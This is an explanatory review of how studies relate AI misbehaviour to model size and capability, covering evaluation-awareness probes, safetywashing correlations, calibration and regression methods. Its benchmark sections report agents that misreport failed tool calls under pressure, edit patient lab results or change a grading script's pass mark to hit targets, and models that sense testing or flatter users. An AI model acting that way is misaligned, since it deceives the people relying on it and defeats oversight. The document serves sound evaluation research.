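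Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) developed the method on one model with 70 billion parameters in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. Later scaling studies applied it to many models in roughly the same way. A researcher feeds a model 203 pairs of short texts, one representing a test and the other real use. Subtracting the average activation for real use from the average for tests gives a direction in the model's internal space, called a probe. The researcher then calculates how far the activations for each of 400 new prompts, half from tests and half from deployment, point along that direction.

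The result is an AUROC, the chance that the probe correctly orders a randomly chosen pair of prompts, one of each kind. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model's score is the highest AUROC across all its layers.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied this to 15 models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They report that the distance of the AUROC from 0.5 grows as a power law in model size across four families, and that the law allows forecasts for larger models. They do not give the exponent needed for such forecasts. The power law also cannot hold indefinitely, because the distance cannot exceed 0.5.

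*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested the claim on 11 models, with more sizes per family.

| Family | Size (billions) | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) | Accuracy when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 | 0.792 | 0.97 | 48% |
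| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 | 0.754 | 0.02 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 | 0.730 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.586 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.873 | 0.38 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 0.694 | 0.43 | 52% |

As the models get larger, AUROC rises, falls and partly recovers in Qwen2.5, but declines at every step in Gemma 2. With 400 prompts, an AUROC near 0.7 has an uncertainty of about ±0.05. The drop from 3 to 7 billion parameters in Qwen2.5 is therefore probably real, but the recovery at 14 billion could be noise. The decline in Gemma 2 is far too large to be sampling noise.

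The trend also depends on the outcome measure. Within Qwen2.5, AUROC barely correlates with the logarithm of size (−0.12), but accuracy when Manek asked the models directly correlates at 0.55. Six models are too few to be confident about either figure. Still, a reader who saw only the accuracy figure would conclude that larger Qwen models are more aware of being tested. In Gemma 2, both measures fall as size increases.

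### The family that one study excluded

Qwen2.5 is the only model family that both studies tested, and their results for it largely agree. Chaudhary and colleagues saw no increase with size in Qwen2.5. They put those results in an appendix and left the family out of their main analysis, citing earlier reports that Qwen models had been trained on benchmark questions, whereas Manek made the family the centre of the study.

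Contamination is a reasonable worry, but Chaudhary and colleagues relied on reports about other benchmarks. Manek checked the test prompts directly. He first gave each model the first 60% of a question and had it write the rest, and the Qwen models reproduced the originals no better than the other models did. Every model also predicted the test prompts less well than comparable questions, whereas memorisation would have made the test prompts easier to predict. These checks cannot rule out that Qwen models were trained on a lot of general discussion about AI testing, and the comparison questions overlap somewhat with the test prompts.

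The bigger problem is that Chaudhary and colleagues justified excluding Qwen partly by its unusual results. Removing a family because its results look anomalous limits the law to families that fit it, and makes models look more regular than they are in general. It would be safer to set the contamination rule before measuring awareness, or to report the trend with and without Qwen.

One of the anomalies, a very early peak in probe performance, also appears in a family that Chaudhary and colleagues kept. Their probe worked best at layer 2 of Qwen2.5-32B and at layer 3 of Gemma-3-27B, which they call an outlier. Manek found the same early peak in the two largest Qwen2.5 models, but a peak near the end of the network in the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models.

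This movement makes the axis harder to interpret, whatever the trend. Manek tentatively suggests that larger models may register the overall context of a prompt in their early layers, while smaller ones need most of their layers to work it out from local cues. Alternatively, a probe on the first few layers may pick up the wording or layout of the prompts, since those layers have done little processing. In that case, the scores of small and large models measure different things, and a curve through them would not show one ability growing or shrinking.

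Taking the best layer also favours larger models slightly, because they usually have more layers to choose from. Both scaling studies chose the layer on the same 400 prompts used for the final score, so some of the chosen layers will have done well by luck. Nguyen and colleagues compared their probes with random directions and with simple rules based on prompt length. Neither scaling study reports such a baseline, which would show how much of a score like 0.586 comes from choosing the best of many layers.

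### Pooled trends and trends within families

Pooling models from several families can reverse a trend. In the following invented example, misbehaviour falls with size in both families.

| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 4 and 16 billion parameters) | 12% | 10% | 8% |
| B (8, 32 and 128 billion parameters) | 24% | 22% | 20% |

Within each family, every fourfold increase in size lowers misbehaviour by 2 percentage points. But a straight line fitted to all six models rises by about 2.6 points per fourfold increase, because the developer with the larger models also has the worse training recipe. The pooled line correctly describes these six models, but it wrongly predicts that misbehaviour will rise when developer B builds a bigger one. Giving each family its own baseline in the analysis corrects this error.

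Manek thinks something like this happened with the power law, since Chaudhary and colleagues had only one or two sizes for most families. They had five sizes of Gemma 3, two each of Llama 3.1 and Phi-3, and one GPT-OSS model. Two sizes are not enough to show a family's direction if the true path goes up and down. Of the 15 possible pairs among Manek's six Qwen2.5 models, 7 show an increase with size and 8 show a decrease.

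As in the emergent misalignment data, the largest models strongly influence the trend. The only models above 20 billion parameters named in the main analysis by Chaudhary and colleagues are Gemma-3-27B, which departs from the trend, and Llama-3.1-70B. The forecast for larger models therefore depends heavily on one model from another family. Manek's sweep ends at 32 billion parameters, so it cannot show whether awareness rises beyond that. Pooling all of Manek's models gives a correlation of −0.55 between AUROC and the logarithm of size, with an interval from −0.87 to 0.07, so the pooled estimate is in the opposite direction from the published law. Part of that negative slope comes from the smallest Llama model, which has the highest AUROC.

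Pooling explains less of the disagreement about emergent misalignment. In Schreiber and Goldstein's data, the average effect rises with size within the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, from 0.00 at 4 billion parameters to 0.27 at 30 billion and 1.12 at 235 billion. It also rises between the two GPT-OSS models, from −0.97 to 0.23. Among the Llama models, it rises from 0.07 to 1.53 between Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, but stays near zero for the instruction-tuned models at both 8 and 70 billion parameters.

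The evidence for a size trend is weakest among the largest models, because three of the four largest have no smaller relative in the study. These are DeepSeek-V3.1 and its base version, which are the same size, and GPT-4o, which is OpenAI's only closed model in the sample. Without these three, the correlation between the effect and the logarithm of size falls from 0.75 to 0.49, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.85. Fine-tuning a smaller DeepSeek model with a similar recipe would show whether the large effect in DeepSeek-V3.1 comes from its size or from how DeepSeek trains its models.

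## Which safety measures follow general capability

Safety tests require some of the same skills as ordinary exams, such as reading and reasoning, so safety scores can rise with scale even if the models' tendency to misbehave stays the same. To measure how common this is, Ren and colleagues ran the 26 chat models used for their capability score on benchmarks of alignment, ethics, bias, truthfulness, calibration, resistance to attack and dangerous knowledge. For each benchmark, they calculated a capabilities correlation, which is the Spearman correlation across models between benchmark results and capability scores. They also calculated the correlation with training compute for 21 of the models.

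Around half of the benchmarks closely followed capability. Safetywashing means presenting a gain in general capability as progress on safety. For example, a developer could train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise and announce a more honest model, even though nothing in the training was aimed at honesty.

The table gives their results for chat models. They reversed scales where necessary so that a higher score means a safer model. A positive correlation therefore means that more capable models tend to score as safer. The correlations are percentages, and 100% means the two rankings are identical.

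| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| ANLI | Reasoning questions chosen to fool older models | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people would prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 77.7% | 77.2% |
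| AdvGLUE | Language questions with typos and rewordings | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two models | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated attack strings | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts people wrote to defeat refusals | −31.4% | −15.2% |
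| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding prejudiced guesses | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| TAP | Resisting attacks written by another model | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical moves in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, chemistry | Lacking knowledge useful for chemical weapons | −81.1% | −83.0% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86.0% | −85.7% |
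| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing. ETHICS, ANLI and TruthfulQA correlate about that strongly with the capability score. Their correlations are also higher than those of four of the score's twelve components, including the mathematics tests MATH and GSM8K.

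Some of these tests have a mostly indirect connection to safety. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena count as alignment benchmarks because many developers define alignment as giving people the answers they prefer, and people prefer competent answers. GPQA is included because researchers use it to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a model that knows more than its supervisors.

Making questions adversarial does not always weaken their correlation with capability. Scores on the ordinary language questions from which AdvGLUE was built have a 61.7% correlation with capability, and adding typos and rewordings leaves it almost unchanged at 65.5%. The correlation can also differ between two halves of one benchmark. BBQ asks about people from different social groups. In its ambiguous half, the text does not contain the answer, so a model that names someone is guessing from a stereotype,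 and the correlation with capability is −37.3%. In the other half, the text contains the answer, which makes it a reading test, and the correlation is 76.8%. This second half was meant only as a comparison, but Google DeepMind has reported it as a safety result.

The compute column matches the capability column closely at the top and bottom of the table. In the middle, the two often differ by 15 to 25 points. Some of this difference may come from the five models missing from the compute column.

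### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Researchers want language models to be well calibrated too, so that users know when to rely on them. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. Another is the root mean squared calibration error, which compares only a model's confidence with how often it is right at that level.

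Across the chat models, the correlation with accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU is 95.5% for the Brier score and 20.1% for calibration error. The correlations are similar for image classifiers, at 98.5% and 15.2%. Although both measures are used to test calibration, they lead to opposite conclusions about whether it follows capability.

Ren and colleagues explain the gap by splitting the Brier score into two parts. If c is the model's confidence in its answer and a(c) is the share of answers it gets right at that confidence, then

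Brier score = average of (a(c) − c)² + average of a(c) × (1 − a(c))

The left-hand term is the squared calibration error. The right-hand term, called refinement, shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%, whatever the model's confidence.

Suppose a weak model always reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A stronger model always reports 99% confidence and is right 90% of the time. It is overconfident by nine points, but its Brier score is 0.0081 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.098. The overconfident model gets a much lower (better) score because it is right more often.

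The Brier score is still useful for comparing calibration methods on one model, because the model's accuracy barely changes between methods. It becomes misleading when used to compare models of different ability, as in a scale sweep. There, it would have made calibration appear to improve steadily with capability, whereas calibration error shows hardly any trend. Calibration error also shows that chat training worsens calibration, since the chat models' error was 11.5% higher on average than the base models'.

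### What a negative correlation means

Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40% as low, which makes their description of the negative ones somewhat confusing. They call the MACHIAVELLI and sycophancy results low correlations in one part of the paper, but list sycophancy among the "significant negative correlations" in the conclusion. The correlation between capability and sycophancy scores is −66.8%, about as strong as the average correlation between two of their capability benchmarks (67.5%), and its negative sign means that more capable models tend to be more sycophantic.

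The loose wording does little harm to their own argument. They want to know which tests a developer could use for safetywashing, and nobody can advertise a larger model as safer on a test where larger models do worse. A test with a correlation of zero is as useless for that purpose as one with −67%, but the difference matters when plotting misalignment against capability. A correlation near zero means that capability is a poor guide to the behaviour, so the cause must lie elsewhere, perhaps in the developer's safety training. A strongly negative correlation means that the behaviour will probably get worse as models improve, unless developers intervene.

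The WMDP results are the clearest case. The benchmark consists of factual questions about biology, chemistry and computer security, and a model scores as safer by getting them wrong. The biology score's correlation of −87.5% with the capability score is therefore unsurprising, given that MedQA, an ordinary medical exam, correlates with capability at 89.7%. The WMDP result reflects what models know and doesn't show whether they would help someone build a weapon.

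A sample of 26 models is also too small to support a sharp cutoff at 40%. By the Fisher transformation, a measured correlation of 40% has a 95% interval from about 1% to 68%. The interval for MACHIAVELLI's −49.9% runs from −74% to −14%, and the one for BBQ's −37.3% includes zero. The intervals would be wider if they accounted for similarities between related models, since eight of the 26 belong to Alibaba's Qwen1.5 series. The results at the two ends of the table are secure, but the order of those in between is uncertain.

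A rank correlation also ignores how much the models' scores differ. MACHIAVELLI scores changed little between models, so a correlation of −50% there may reflect differences too small to matter in practice. Ren and colleagues therefore also look at slope, which is how much a score changes as capability rises. A benchmark is prone to safetywashing when both its correlation and its slope are high.

### Knowledge and propensity

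Scores on tests of moral knowledge seem to rise with capability, while scores on tests of propensity do not. More capable models do better on ETHICS, which tests whether a model can recognise what is morally relevant in a situation, but worse on MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test, which measure what a model does.

Ren and colleagues suggest this as a possible distinction but warn against relying on it. They want researchers to measure each new benchmark's correlation with capability instead of arguing about what it should be. Their own data support the warning, because tests that sound alike often have very different correlations. ANLI and GCG both use inputs designed to trick a model, yet ANLI correlates with capability at 81.5% and GCG at −28.4%. Among image classifiers, accuracy on naturally confusing photographs correlates with ordinary accuracy at 97.9%, while resistance to deliberately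 altered pixels correlates at −41.8%.

Following instructions is arguably a propensity too, and its correlation with general capability depends on difficulty. The correlation is 57.8% on IFEval, which sets requirements that a program can check, such as a word count. On RuLES, a set of games with explicit rules, it is 41.6% for simple cases and 16.1% when the user tries to talk the model into breaking a rule.

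A benchmark's scoring can affect its correlation with capability as much as its content does. When models write their own answers to TruthfulQA's questions, the correlation depends on whether non-answers earn credit and whether the model has had chat training. For chat models, the share of truthful answers has a 32.8% correlation with capability. This rises to 72.9% if answers must also be informative, so that "I have no comment" earns nothing. For base models, the correlation is 74.7% for truthfulness alone and 49.6% for the stricter score.

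All the models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, and the strongest was Mixtral 8x22B. Since then, researchers have built propensity tests for agents and run them on far more capable models.

### Deception under pressure

*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests nine closed models on 1,532 workplace tasks in 28 professional settings. Each task has two versions with the same facts, files and tools. The neutral version contains routine instructions, and the other adds an inducement to deceive, such as a threat of replacement, a reward, weak checking or a conflicting demand. An agent counts as deceptive if it misrepresents facts available to it, for example by reporting a successful download after a tool call has shown that the file does not exist.

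This design deals with two of the problems above. Because the agent has the relevant facts, a false report is less likely to come from ignorance. Each model also attempts both versions, so its general ability largely cancels out of the increase in deception between them. The table shows the percentage of tasks with deception, first in the neutral version and then with the inducement. "Long tasks" run over many steps, with new facts arriving along the way.

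| Model | Tool use | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.1 → 66.6 | 13.2 → 28.0 | 54.7 → 97.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.1 → 36.2 | 22.2 → 68.1 | 53.1 → 78.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3 → 36.0 | 20.4 → 64.4 | 58.3 → 83.3 |
| GPT 5.6-Terra | 4.5 → 45.5 | 11.1 → 27.3 | 5.5 → 84.7 |
| GPT 5.6-Sol | 2.2 → 36.8 | 1.6 → 31.7 | 1.5 → 47.8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 19.1 → 78.4 | 7.2 → 43.5 | 50.5 → 98.5 |
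| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 23.8 → 80.6 | 4.3 → 21.9 | 21.7 → 99.5 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.0 → 54.8 | 4.9 → 40.1 | 3.1 → 99.6 |
| GLM 5.3-Flash | 4.9 → 27.1 | 2.2 → 10.7 | 33.1 → 94.0 |

Xu and colleagues compared these rates with each model's score on a similar capability benchmark published by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis. In tool use, more capable models generally deceived less under inducement, but in coding they had a weak tendency to deceive more. In long tasks, five of the nine models deceived at least 94% of the time, which leaves little room for capability to make a difference.

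The Claude models show the reversal within one family. Haiku 4.5, the oldest and weakest of the three, deceived almost twice as often as Opus 5 in tool use but less than half as often in coding. Any model can claim that a failed download worked, but cheating on a coding task may take more skill, because the model has to find a way around the tests. If so, Haiku's lower rate in coding is partly a floor effect.

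Models of similar capability can also deceive at different rates. GLM 5.3-Flash and GPT 5.6-Sol have similar scores on the ability benchmark for long tasks, but under inducement they deceived in 94.0% and 47.8% of cases, respectively. Claude models also deceived more than GPT models of similar coding ability. A single capability score could not have predicted these gaps, which suggest differences in how developers train their models.

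A model's deception rate can also change a lot with the details of the test. In a separate experiment on tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 5 deceived 58.7% of the time with one inducement but 19.3% with four combined, mostly because it refused more often with four. Xu and colleagues suspect that the heavier manipulation was easier to recognise. This 39-point drop is about as large as the gap between Opus 5 and GPT 5.6-Terra in coding, so a different mix of inducements might have produced a different relationship between deception and capability.

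### Breaking rules to reach a target

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* introduces ODCV-Bench, which gives an agent a numerical target that it cannot reach honestly. In one scenario, the agent must invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. It can report the shortfall or edit the other patients' laboratory results. Each of the 40 scenarios has two wordings, one that demands the target and one that only presents it as desirable. Four judge models rate every run from 0 to 5, and a median score of 3 or more counts as a violation. In the revised version, which covers models from 2026, violation rates range from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20.

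The researchers looked for an effect of scale by comparing a smaller and a larger model in each of two families across the 80 runs.

| Family | Same outcome | Larger model worse | Larger model better | Violation rate, smaller → larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, 20 → 120 billion parameters | 66 | 10 | 4 | 28.8% → 36.2% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion → Max-Preview | 66 | 1 | 13 | 43.8% → 28.8% |

Results improve with size in Qwen3.6 and decline in gpt-oss, but the evidence for the decline is weaker. If size made no difference, a split at least as uneven as gpt-oss's 10 to 4 would occur by chance about 18% of the time, and one at least as uneven as Qwen3.6's 13 to 1 only about 0.2% of the time. These figures treat the two wordings of a scenario as independent, which makes both results look slightly stronger than they are. The improvement in Qwen3.6 is therefore probably real, while the decline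 in gpt-oss may not be. The researchers assume that the models in a family share a training method, but they cannot check this for Max-Preview, a closed model.

Their transcripts suggest how extra ability could make behaviour either safer or less safe. In one scenario, an agent has to grade students, and at least 85% must pass. The smaller gpt-oss model ran the grading script, got a 71% pass rate and stopped. The larger one read the script, found it could change the pass mark, and tried several lower and higher marks until everyone passed. In a medical scenario, the smaller Qwen model left out a scan for a patient with severe abdominal pain and fever because the scan would have exceeded the cost target. The larger one recognised a possible surgical emergency, ordered the scan and accepted the poor cost rating.

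The larger model in both families was better at recognising its own violations, although it committed less misconduct in only one family. The researchers asked each model to judge its violations, without telling it to excuse or condemn them. The smaller gpt-oss model called 14 of its 23 violations unethical and the larger one 26 of 29. For Qwen3.6, the figures were 25 of 35 and 22 of 23. These results fit the distinction between knowledge and propensity, but the pattern is weaker across developers. GPT-5.5 recognised 82.4% of its violations, a smaller share than several less capable models did.

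A low violation rate can also hide incompetence. Llama-4-Maverick has the second-lowest rate, 16.2%, but its average severity rating of 1.68 is almost the same as that of Qwen3.6-27B, which broke the rules in 43.8% of runs. The rubric gives negligence, honest mistakes and some unfinished tasks a 2, just below the cut-off for a violation. Llama therefore seems to have often done the job badly, and a more capable model with the same inclinations might have broken the rules more often.

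Safety does not change in a consistent direction between model generations either. The researchers compared nine models with their predecessors and found a higher violation rate in four families and a lower one in five. Only the increases for Grok (22.8 points, interval 11.3 to 34.8) and GPT (14.9 points, interval 4.9 to 26.2) are clearly larger than chance. Average severity, however, fell clearly in the GLM, Minimax and Gemini families. If capability rose in every family, as developers usually intend, safety did not consistently improve with it.

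### Systematic and random errors

Deception and rule-breaking tests count how often a model misbehaves. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask instead whether a model fails in the same way each time. A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal is the classic worry about misalignment. One that does something different on every attempt is more like an industrial accident waiting to happen. The researchers separate the two by giving a model the same question at least 30 times and splitting its error into parts:

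error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0 (always wrong in the same way) to 1 (wrong only at random).

Hägele and colleagues measured how incoherence changes with size in Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. They grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a stand-in for difficulty. As models grew, their errors became more systematic on easy questions and more random on the hardest group, though the researchers call the second trend noisy. Accuracy improved with size in every group.

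Model size may matter less than task length. On the science test GPQA, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer, and the relationship was nearly identical for every size of Qwen3. Plotting against reasoning length would therefore put the Qwen3 models on almost the same line, while plotting against parameters or capability would not. Longer tasks also left more room for random errors in a controlled experiment, where researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, they learned the right target faster than they learned to move towards it reliably, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

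Incoherence, however, depends partly on ability. Suppose a question has two options, answers are scored by squared error, and the model picks the right one with probability p. The error is then 2(1 − p), the squared bias is 2(1 − p)² and the variance is 2p(1 − p). Incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is therefore p. A model that improves from 60% to 90% correct automatically goes from an incoherence of 0.6 to 0.9, even if the way it fails has not changed. The main results use a different formula, based on logarithms of probabilities, but the researchers report the same overall pattern with squared error. This effect alone does not determine the trend, as the fall on easy questions shows, because adding up many questions gives the most weight to those the model still gets badly wrong.

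The size trends also come from exam questions and an artificial optimisation task, so they concern mistakes in general. Hägele and colleagues do not think their tasks involved badly specified training goals, and they expect bias to dominate where such goals exist. If a developer accidentally rewards the wrong behaviour, a more capable model could learn it more consistently. Their results therefore give some reason to expect accidents from larger models on hard tasks, but are much weaker evidence that larger models will not pursue the wrong goal.

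### Correlation and what a test measures

Several of these studies object to the original analysis on the grounds that a correlation between a safety benchmark and a capability score does not show that the benchmark measures capability. Among schoolchildren, for example, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. More capable models might be more truthful because they know more, or the developers with the largest budgets might also spend the most on safety training. In either case, TruthfulQA could be a good test of truthfulness and still correlate with capability at 81%.

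The objection is right that Ren and colleagues go further than their data when they read a high correlation as a sign that a benchmark "likely measures capabilities". But part of their answer is that if a benchmark captures a real safety property that improves whenever models become more capable, the property will probably keep improving without help. Safety researchers would then do better to work on problems that scale does not solve. This advice is the same whether the benchmark measures capability or something that capability produces.

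They also respond to researchers who say that a benchmark is useful as long as people apply it correctly, for instance by comparing safety methods on one fixed model. In principle this removes the problem, as with the Brier score, but they argue that such rules tend to break down once a benchmark becomes popular, because the easiest way to get a better score is to use a better model. For example, early metrics for how well image classifiers handle blurred or noisy pictures corrected for general accuracy, but later work dropped the correction. They therefore prefer tests with the correction built in, such as calibration error.

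The practical answer depends on the trend continuing, and there is reason to doubt that it will. Ren and colleagues think that ANLI may have measured something distinct in earlier models, and they recommend checking correlations again as training methods change. Amin's results, if they hold, show that truthfulness falls as reasoning improves in small models and rises only in larger ones, so the trend could reverse again.

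The size of a correlation also depends on which models a study includes. Ren and colleagues' models range from half a billion to well over a hundred billion parameters, and such a wide range produces high correlations. If the relationship is linear with even scatter, a correlation of 81% falls to about 57% among models whose capability varies half as much, and to 42% among those that vary a third as much. A customer choosing between two leading models is comparing models of similar capability, so a benchmark that mostly followed capability across the full range could still help her compare their safety.

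The same arithmetic can also make the correlation in newer tests look too weak. Xu and colleagues tested nine fairly strong models, so capability might predict deception better across a wider range. But a wider range would include models too weak to deceive competently, and their low deception rates would themselves create a trend. A correlation alone cannot separate these possibilities, so *Safety, or Just Capability?* uses regression to estimate what remains of agents' safety scores after accounting for capability.

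## Separating size from capability with regression

Larger models are usually also more capable, so when misbehaviour rises with size, either property could be responsible. Researchers often try to tell them apart with regression, which fits an equation to a set of models:

misbehaviour = a + b × size + c × capability

Size here means the logarithm of the parameter count. The coefficient b estimates how much misbehaviour changes when size rises by one unit and capability stays the same. Depending on the causal relationships between the variables, b may capture only part of the effect of size, or it may not reflect an effect of size at all.

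### Total and direct effects

Making a model bigger makes it more capable, and the added capability may change how it behaves. Statisticians call a variable that passes on a cause's effect in this way a mediator. Size might also change behaviour in other ways, for instance if a model with more weights absorbs harmful training examples more thoroughly than its test scores would suggest. The total effect of size includes all of these changes, and the direct effect is the part that does not go through capability.

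*Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, uses simulated data to show how including a mediator in a regression changes the estimated effect. Each unit of the cause raises the outcome by 0.35 directly and raises a mediator by 0.2. Each unit of the mediator raises the outcome by 0.65, which adds 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.13, so the total effect of the cause is 0.48. A regression on the cause alone gives 0.48, while a regression that includes the mediator gives 0.35. If the cause were model size and the mediator capability, a researcher who reported 0.35 as the effect of building a larger model would understate that effect by more than a quarter.

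Controls are variables that a researcher adds to a regression to hold them constant. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2020), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, sort them into good, bad and neutral ones, depending on whether they bring the estimate closer to the effect the researcher wants. A mediator is a bad control for the total effect because including it blocks part of that effect. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) points out that researchers often want to know the direct effect, in which case they should include the mediator.

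| Question | Effect needed | Include capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Will misbehaviour rise if a developer builds a bigger model with the same recipe? | Total | No |
| Is the larger of two equally capable models the riskier one? | Direct | Yes |
| Can a small, capable model stand in for a large one in experiments? | Direct, which should be near zero | Yes |

The two effects can have opposite signs. Suppose a tenfold increase in size directly raises misbehaviour by 6 percentage points, but the resulting gain in capability lowers it by 6. A plot against size is then flat, while a regression that includes capability estimates a size effect of +6 points. The flat line is the better guide for a developer predicting how the next model will behave. The +6 is useful for choosing between two models of different sizes with the same test scores.

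*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) comes close to measuring a mediator between model size and persuasion. The researchers had 24 models write 720 messages on ten US political issues and tested them on 25,982 people. Larger models wrote more persuasive messages, with sharply diminishing returns, but their advantage seemed to come entirely from task completion, meaning writing coherently and staying on topic. Size therefore had a total effect on persuasion but apparently little direct effect beyond this basic competence. The researchers concluded that further scaling would do little to make written messages of this kind more persuasive.

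### Confounders and hidden common causes

Researchers need to control for confounders whether they are estimating the total or the direct effect of size, but for mediators only when estimating the direct effect. In scale sweeps, the main confounders are the developer, the training recipe and the release date.

Including capability creates a problem of its own if something the researcher has not measured affects both capability and behaviour. Data quality is a likely candidate. Suppose that capability is simply the sum of a model's size and the quality of its training data, that developers choose the two independently, and that better data reduces misbehaviour while size does nothing:

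capability = size + data quality

misbehaviour = −data quality

Since data quality equals capability minus size, misbehaviour also equals size minus capability. A regression on size alone correctly gives an effect of 0. Adding capability to the regression changes the coefficient on size to 1, so larger models look more dangerous than smaller ones of equal capability. This happens because a small model can match a large one only by having better data, which also makes it behave better. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* describes this general pattern and warns that it can produce a direct effect where none exists. Adding data quality to the regression would solve the problem, but developers rarely publish the information needed to measure it.

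Safety behaviour can also affect the capability score. A model trained to refuse very readily may decline some harmless exam questions and lose points. Cinelli and colleagues show that controlling for a consequence of the outcome, which here is safety behaviour, generally biases the estimate too. They stress that nobody can classify a control as good or bad from the data alone. A mediator and a confounder can produce exactly the same correlations, so distinguishing them requires knowledge of how the variables arise.

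Some researchers deal with this uncertainty by running a regression with every plausible combination of controls and looking at the spread of results. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) presents the objection from the causal literature that researchers can't determine the right controls until they have specified an effect and a causal structure. Size coefficients from regressions with and without capability estimate different things, so their average estimates neither.

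### Partial correlation

With a dozen models, researchers often summarise the relationship with a partial correlation instead of a full regression. It is the correlation left between two variables after removing what a third variable predicts about each. With S for size, B for behaviour and C for capability, the formula is

partial r = (r_SB − r_SC × r_BC) / √((1 − r_SC²) × (1 − r_BC²))

The formula subtracts r_SC × r_BC, the correlation between size and behaviour that capability alone would produce, and rescales what remains.

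Suppose size correlates with misbehaviour at 0.67, as Schreiber and Goldstein found for emergent misalignment. Suppose also, with invented figures, that size correlates with capability at 0.90 and capability with misbehaviour at 0.70. The partial correlation between size and misbehaviour, controlling for capability, is then (0.67 − 0.90 × 0.70) / √((1 − 0.90²)(1 − 0.70²)) ≈ 0.04 / 0.31 ≈ 0.13. In this example, size would seem to be related to misbehaviour almost entirely through capability.

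If the correlation between capability and misbehaviour is 0.60 instead, the numerator becomes 0.67 − 0.54 = 0.13 and the denominator 0.35. The partial correlation between size and misbehaviour is then 0.37, so size seems to have a moderate effect of its own. The partial correlation between capability and misbehaviour, controlling for size, falls from 0.30 to about zero.

Thirteen models are too few to tell these two situations apart. A measured correlation of 0.70 from 13 models has a 95% interval of about 0.24 to 0.90, so 0.60 and 0.70 are practically the same result. The partial correlations are just as uncertain. The Fisher transformation, with N − 4 in place of N − 3, gives 95% intervals of −0.48 to 0.65 for the first and −0.26 to 0.78 for the second.

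A training experiment shows what the formula can add to published figures. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to please simulated users. Some users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded short-sighted or harmful advice, such as encouragement to start smoking. The outcome measure was the largest gap during training between how harmfully a model treated gameable users and other users. The models come from Ren and colleagues' list, so each already had a capability score.

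The experiment had three environments. The model acts as a life coach in Therapy Talk and as a general chatbot in Action Advice. In the third, it discusses politics and can flatter the user's ideology. Eshuijs and colleagues report the Spearman correlations of harm with size and with capability, but not the partial correlations. The last two columns estimate these with the formula, assuming that size and capability correlate at 0.8 across these models.

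| Environment | Harm and size | Harm and capability | Size, capability removed | Capability, size removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy Talk | −0.84 | −0.63 | −0.72 | 0.13 |
| Action Advice | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Political questions | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.44 |

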